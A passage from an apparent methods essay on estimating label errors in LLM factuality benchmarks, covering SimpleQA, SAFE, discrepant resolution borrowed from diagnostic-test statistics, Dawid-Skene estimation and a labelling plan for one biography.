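"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models", the paper that introduced SimpleQA, estimates the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to drive or fly. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and two reputable websites gave different dates. The estimate misses any mistake made by all three people who answered a question. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so they may often have read the same page.

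The way Wei and colleagues collected the questions may also have raised the share of wrong labels. They wanted a hard test, so writers could keep a question only if at least one of four model answers was marked wrong. When the writer's own answer is wrong, a correct model answer is marked wrong, and the question is kept. Suppose that writers get 4% of 1,000 draft questions wrong, and that all four model answers are correct for 60% of the good questions. The filter keeps 384 of the 960 good questions but all 40 of the bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 4% to 9%. The second person's answers are then needed to catch them.

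Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set down to 1,000 questions. It would be easy to assume that the other 3,326 had wrong answers, but few of them did:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (Original set) | | 55.1 |
| Same source as another question, or very similar | 1,662 | 54.4 |
| Website restricts use by AI companies | 809 | 55.0 |
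| Too many on the same topic or with the same type of answer | 637 | 54.0 |
| Ambiguous, or sources disagree | 145 | 56.5 |
| (Numerical answers now accept a range) | 0 | 58.4 |
| Too easy | 73 | 55.6 |

The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. Only 145 removals, or 4% of all removals, were for doubtful answers. They made up 12% of the questions that reached that step, much more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because in the earlier steps Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, which would have kept bad labels in.

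Removing the doubtful questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.5 points. Grading numbers less strictly added another 1.9. For example, graders accepted anything from 8,199 to 8,365 as the number of UN volunteers on certain missions, instead of exactly 8,282. Haas and colleagues then removed questions that the leading models all got right, and the score fell back to 55.6. This was close to the original score, so comparing only the first and last scores would hide the effect of the corrections.

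The rankings hardly changed, although GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost around four points. The drops are probably due to how the questions were selected rather than to better labels. Haas and colleagues used three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find difficult questions, so the new set contains a larger share of questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and probably a larger share that are hard for other Claude models.

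### More claims or more annotators

Labels cost money, so an evaluator has to choose between labelling many claims once and labelling fewer claims several times. Suppose there is enough for 3,000 labels, and each annotator gets a random 10% of claims wrong. With three annotators per claim, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%, but covers 1,000 claims instead of 3,000. Two systems take the test, one truly 90% accurate and the other 88%:

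| | 3,000 claims, one label each | 1,000 claims, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy of the better system | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| Expected gap between the systems | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Typical chance error in the gap (one standard error) | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

Three labels per claim bring the score closer to the true 90%, but single labels are more reliable for deciding which system is better. With single labels, the gap between the systems' scores is twice as large as the typical chance error, compared with 1.3 times as large with three labels per claim. Single labels keep this advantage at any rate of random error below 50%. The calculation assumes that the errors are random and that new claims cost nothing extra to collect.

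*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. In its data, 13 to 15 systems had translated 181 documents, and three professional translators had marked the errors in each translation. Riley and colleagues drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often one study confirmed all the significant differences found in another. For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

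Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document helped even more. For translations into German, this roughly doubled the stability compared with assigning the work at random, because a strict rater is then strict with all the systems. Evaluators of biographies could likewise give one annotator all the models' biographies of the same person.

Riley and colleagues tested only expert raters, with at most three per item. They also note that a stable ranking could still be wrong, and that they studied only how systems rank, not how good any one system is.

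Other researchers recommend far more raters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied tasks such as rating how toxic a comment is, and treated the whole spread of opinion as the truth. They simulated one model whose ratings followed the same spread as people's and another that was slightly off, then tested how easily an evaluator could tell them apart. When they measured the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, using up to 100 raters per item could work better than adding items. With only a few raters, the human mean is so uncertain that even the model that matches people seems far from it.

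The best balance between items and raters depended on the measure, even for the same kind of data. When Homan and colleagues counted only the items on which each model came closer to the human mean, more items and fewer raters worked better. Small changes in the human mean often don't affect which model is closer, so extra raters add less.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, add that most studies treat every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. In one dataset of toxic comments, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 comments. To detect a difference in accuracy between two simulated models, Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they accounted for them. One rater per comment was still best for accuracy, but 20 were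 best for the average distance from the human ratings. In a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, even accuracy required 40 raters per item, because opinions were divided and a small group's majority predicted the larger group's poorly.

These studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest, because they answer different questions:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Where to spend the next label |
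|---|---|
| Which system makes fewer errors on average | On a new claim, as Riley and colleagues found for translations |
| How closely a model matches the range of human opinion | Usually on another annotator for the same item, as Homan and colleagues found |
| How high a model's true error rate is | On a careful check of a random sample, to measure the label errors |
| Whether one particular claim is true | On better evidence for that claim |

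Most claims in a biography have one right answer, so the case for 100 raters rarely applies to them.

For an ordinary factuality benchmark, a sensible plan is to label most claims once and spend part of the budget carefully checking a random sample, including claims nobody has disputed. The evaluator should also record who labelled each claim. A single harsh annotator can affect hundreds of labels, and without that record those labels look like hundreds of independent judgments.

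## Combining sources when none is perfect

An evaluator with two imperfect sets of labels for the same claims can combine them with the least work by keeping the labels that agree and rechecking only the claims on which they differ. A well-known claim about automatic fact-checking is based on this kind of recheck.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

In 2024 Google DeepMind published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks long answers using a language model and Google Search. Like other checkers, it splits an answer into self-contained facts and decides whether the search results support each one. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question, then searches Google five times for each remaining fact by default.

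The researchers compared SAFE's labels with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. The two matched 72% of the time, leaving roughly 4,500 disagreements. SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the crowd workers. The researchers wrote that language models "can achieve superhuman rating performance".

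Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises hype, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared it to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that the claim needed a comparison with expert fact-checkers. Marcus has a good point, because crowd workers can set a very low standard. In the study of story summaries, workers from one website passed 97% of the summaries, while the researchers passed 45%.

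The recheck also covered only the disagreements. On the other 72% of facts, SAFE and the crowd workers could both have been wrong. SAFE's accuracy therefore depends on a number that the recheck didn't measure:

| Agreed labels that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Crowd workers' accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 79% |
| 10% | 86% | 72% |
| 20% | 79% | 64% |

SAFE leads by about 15 points in every row, so the recheck is decent evidence that SAFE did better than these workers, though much weaker evidence of how good SAFE was.

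*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested SAFE on 786 facts from generated biographies. Three annotators who could search the whole web labelled every fact, regardless of SAFE's verdict, and their majority label served as the ground truth. SAFE agreed with that label on 84.5% of the facts. FActScore's automatic checker, which looked at a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 70.0%. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the claim came from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, whose page doesn't mention the director, although the film's page does.

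Zhao and colleagues also built their own checker, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. BAFE agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the facts at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. But the Google search can only change a verdict from "unsupported" to "supported". If Wikipedia has a birth year wrong and the model repeats it, BAFE accepts the claim without running the search that might have exposed the error.

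### Errors that two tests share

Medical researchers know this problem well. When they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, some of them run a third test on the patients for whom the first two disagree, and then correct the old test's results. The practice is called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration warns against it in the FDA's *Statistical guidance reporting results studies evaluating diagnostic tests*, with an example of 220 people:

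| New test | Old test | People | Of whom really ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. Suppose the third test is perfect. It matches the new test in eight of the nine disagreements. If the researchers correct the old results in those eight cases, the two tests agree on 219 people, or 99.5%. The new test now seems to detect 45 of 46 ill people (98%).

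In fact, 51 people are ill, and the new test catches 44 of them (86%). Both tests missed the same six ill people and wrongly flagged the same healthy person. Nobody retested those seven, because the two tests agreed about them.

The corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, so they can never make the new test look worse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the third test would improve the apparent agreement. Coin flips would resolve four or five of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor, raising agreement to about 98%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, also reports that experts typically advise against the practice because its estimates are biased.

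Running a third test on the disagreements can still be informative if researchers report its results separately. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test for respiratory infections and an established one disagreed on 86 results. A third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers published these counts but didn't change any results, because the third test was fallible too and had only been used on disputed samples.

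Repairing a benchmark by examining items where model answers differ from the key has the same limit. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for errors in the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which models tended to favour one answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then searched authoritative sources for 998 of these and found the key wrong in 23.8%. The paper reports this as a share of the questions checked, not of the whole benchmark.

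### Checking some of the agreements

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. A method's accuracy is then

(share of disagreements × how often the method is right on them) + (share of agreements × how often the agreed label is right)

If someone had rechecked 300 of the facts on which SAFE and the crowd workers agreed and found 15 wrong labels, SAFE's accuracy would be 0.28 × 0.76 + 0.72 × 0.95, or about 90%.

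The person who does the recheck needs better evidence than the first two sources had, and shouldn't know which source gave which label or whether the sources agreed. Otherwise they may accept the labels the sources agreed on without checking them carefully. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues add that researchers still need to study how well such partial rechecks remove the bias. A random sample is sound in principle, but a small one can easily miss rare errors, and a fallible recheck adds its own errors.

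The recheck should cover both "supported" and "unsupported" labels, because errors in the two directions partly cancel out. Suppose a checker labels 800 of 1,000 claims "supported" and the other 200 "unsupported", and a recheck finds that 3% of the "supported" labels and 35% of the "unsupported" ones are wrong. Correcting those 24 and 70 errors changes the share of supported claims from 80% to about 85%. Rechecking only the "unsupported" labels would give 87%, because it would miss the 24 errors in the model's favour.

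Whoever does the recheck also needs to record which evidence they used, because it can change the result. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual and found that the choice of evidence source or LLM judge changed the scores more than any of the five methods did.

Planted claims with known answers are another way to find errors that everyone shares. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level knowledge label claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were planted among the real ones, and four out of five of these contained a deliberate error, such as a reversed cause and effect. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly.

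An AI verifier then labelled the same claims. When it disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided which label was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, accuracy on the planted claims rose to 90.9%.

Like discrepant resolution, this procedure reviews only disagreements. The planted claims partly make up for that, because they count against the labels even when the specialist and the verifier both miss the error. The 90.9% is therefore much better evidence than a high rate of agreement would be. However, it mostly measures how well the process catches deliberate errors, and real ones may be subtler.

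Huang and colleagues also score each verifier against the labels it helped to revise. Every successful challenge raises the verifier's score, while errors it shares with the benchmark remain and count as correct answers. The FDA advises against judging a medical test by any procedure that uses the test's own results. A benchmark could avoid this problem by scoring each verifier on labels that only other verifiers have challenged.

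### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

A recheck requires someone who can find out the truth, and for many claims no one can. Statisticians can still estimate how accurate several sources are from the pattern of their agreements alone. Their estimates rely on accurate sources agreeing with the others more often than inaccurate ones do.

Count the numbers first. Three sources that each answer "true" or "false" can produce eight patterns, from "true, true, true" to "false, false, false". The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns:

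- the share of claims that are really true
- for each of the three sources, how often it rejects a true claim
- for each of the three sources, how often it accepts a false claim

Seven numbers are enough to work out seven unknowns, provided the sources make their errors independently. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of blood tests for cattle, explains that under this condition, once we know an animal's true state, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. For claims, this means that if the subject has wrongly accepted a false claim, the documents are no more likely to support it than they are to support false claims in general.

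Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do the calculation for patient records with no definitive answers. In outline:

1. Guess how likely each claim is to be true, for example from a majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out how often each source errs on true claims and on false ones.
3. Use these error rates to update the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to the more accurate sources.
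4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the real cases. Treating the majority opinion as the truth gives lower rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, because it counts a man as healthy when two of the three radiologists miss his condition.

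Two sources give only three independent numbers, which is too few to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this by testing two groups. If the share of ill people differs between the groups but each test has the same error rates in both, there are six numbers and six unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of tests for a tapeworm, gives the general rule that R tests require at least R ÷ (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) groups, so two tests need two groups and three tests need one.

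Splitting biographical claims by which model wrote them would work better than splitting them by whether the person is famous or obscure, as long as one model's errors are no harder to spot than the other's. Models write more false claims about obscure people, but Wikipedia also omits more about them, so its error rates would differ between the two groups and the method would give wrong answers.

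### A worked example with three sources

The calculation is much simpler if each source errs equally often on true and false claims. Let s, d and a be the accuracy of the subject, the documents and the annotators. The subject and the documents agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = s × d + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

Now write S = 2s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin flip, and define D and A in the same way. The formula becomes

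2 × agreement − 1 = S × D

Suppose the subject agrees with the documents on 86% of claims and with the annotators on 77%, and the documents agree with the annotators on 74%. Then

S × D = 0.72

S × A = 0.54

D × A = 0.48

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only S:

S² = 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81

So S is 0.9, and the subject's accuracy is 95%. The same steps give 90% for the documents and 80% for the annotators. Nobody has looked up a single claim. (The equations would also fit three sources that are right 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, so we have to assume that they do better than chance.)

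Now suppose that the documents copy from the subject, perhaps because she wrote the biography on her employer's website. The real accuracies stay at 95%, 90% and 80%, and the annotators still work independently. The only thing that changes is how many of the subject's errors appear in the documents too:

| Subject's errors that the documents share | Subject and documents agree | Implied accuracy of subject | Implied accuracy of documents | Implied accuracy of annotators |
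|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten, by chance | 86% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Half | 90% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 78.5% |
| All | 95% | 100.3% | 94.7% | 76.8% |

In the last row, the subject's estimated accuracy is above 100%, which is impossible and a sign that an assumption is wrong, although with a few hundred claims a figure so close to 100% could also be due to chance. The middle row is more dangerous because every number in it looks reasonable. The subject's error rate seems to be 2.6%, about half the true rate, and the annotators, the only independent source, look worse than they are. Walter and Irwig warn that an observer can seem less skilled because the other observers make the same errors as each other.

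In the last row, the subject and the documents disagree on 50 of 1,000 claims, and she is right about all 50. Rechecking only those claims would miss the errors she shares with the documents, so she would seem infallible. A random sample of 100 of the other 950 claims would contain about five of the shared errors, with less than a 1% chance of containing none.

Real sources also tend to make more errors on one kind of claim than on the other. On one dataset, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of the supported claims but only 53% of the unsupported ones, and that another checker did nearly the opposite. In such cases the evaluator needs the full version with seven unknowns, and estimating them takes all seven numbers, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. A fourth source gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which makes a test possible. But Walter and Irwig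 note that the test can easily miss dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes.

Errors in different sources are often correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two typical reasons from medicine: different tests often work in a similar way, and all of them may do worse on mild cases. Factuality labels have both problems. Annotators usually read the same documents that serve as the external source, and an obscure date is hard for everyone.

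More elaborate models allow for some dependence, but the evaluator must choose which kind. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models assuming different kinds of dependence can all fit the data well and still give different accuracy estimates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results from a range of models.

Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on the panel of nine LLM judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. When most of the judges make the same mistake, the votes look the same as they would if those judges were right.

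An impossible or surprising result from these calculations is a good reason to look for copying, but a plausible result doesn't replace a recheck.

### A plan for Oskelund's biography

For the six claims about Marit Oskelund, the evaluator can decide in advance which source settles each kind of claim. Medical researchers call a fixed rule for combining imperfect tests a composite reference standard, and they exclude the test being evaluated. Likewise, the model that wrote the biography, and preferably any closely related model, should not be used to label the claims.

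| Claim | Source that decides | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 March 1979 | Civil register, or a birth certificate she shows the evaluator | Oskelund, from a list she writes before reading the text |
| Doctorate in 2008 | The university's register of degrees | Oskelund's list, and the library catalogue if they differ |
| Won the Halden Prize | The foundation's list of winners | Oskelund's list |
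| Keeps bees | Oskelund | A neighbour, or a photo of the hives |
| Left over a funding dispute | Oskelund, with less confidence than for the bees | Letters or emails from the time |
| A generous mentor | Nobody | None |

Oskelund and the annotator who reads the documents should work separately, and the evaluator should save both sets of labels before anyone discusses them. Where the labels differ, the evaluator should apply the rules for whether a person or a record takes precedence.

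"Cannot be determined" is the right label for a claim that has an answer the evaluator can't obtain. The claim about the bees would get this label if Oskelund declined to say whether she keeps any. So would the claim about the doctorate if the university had lost its register and the remaining sources gave different years. The label is wrong for a claim that an annotator failed to find in a quick search, because the deciding source may still settle it. It is also wrong for "a generous mentor", which has no single answer. That claim needs its own label, such as "not factual", and is left out of the score.

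If only the prize is false, as before, the biography scores 80% on its five factual claims. Documents settle the labels for three of those claims, and on those three alone it scores two out of three, or 67%. Readers should know that the other two labels rest mainly on Oskelund's word.

If she had died before the evaluation and left no letters, the claims about the bees and the funding dispute would be undetermined, and the score would lie between 40% (counting both as false) and 80% (counting both as true). The FDA similarly suggests calculating the figures twice when test results are unclear, counting those results first as positive and then as negative, rather than discarding them.

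A benchmark can't afford to investigate every claim so thoroughly. Suppose it has biographies of 100 people, with 30 factual claims each. The subjects label all 3,000 claims, and annotators find documents that settle 1,800. The two sets of labels agree on 1,650 of these and differ on 150. A third person, who doesn't know who gave which label, then rechecks two groups of claims against better records:

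- all 150 disagreements
- a random 300 of the 1,650 agreements

If 6 of the 300 agreed labels (2%) are wrong, then about 33 of the 1,650 are probably wrong, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 15 to 70. Correcting the six leaves about 27 wrong labels among the benchmark's 1,800, or 1.5%.

This figure doesn't apply to the other 1,200 claims, which only the subjects have labelled. People may well be more reliable about their hobbies than about their reasons for leaving a job, and checking degrees and prizes doesn't measure their reliability on either. The evaluator can ask a neighbour or colleague about a sample of these claims and mix in some false statements about each person, as in the checks on first-hand labels. The results should list the errors found this way on a separate line.

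Along with the scores, the benchmark should publish:

- **The source of each label**, with its date and the reason for the verdict. Huang and colleagues keep a written rationale with every label so that others can challenge it.
- **The original counts.** How many claims did both sources accept, how many did both reject, and how many did only one accept? Readers need the figures from before any discussion or correction.
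- **The claims without a verdict.** "Cannot be determined" and "not factual" need separate totals.
- **The label error rate from the random recheck**, with its margin of error. Godbole and Jia recommend that developers of automatic checkers report errors on supported and unsupported claims separately, and the same advice suits human labels.
- **Any part that language models played**, including in choosing which labels to review.
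- **A version number**, so that nobody compares a score on corrected labels with one on the old labels.

Where subjects have asked for privacy, the evaluator can withhold the claims themselves and still publish all the totals.
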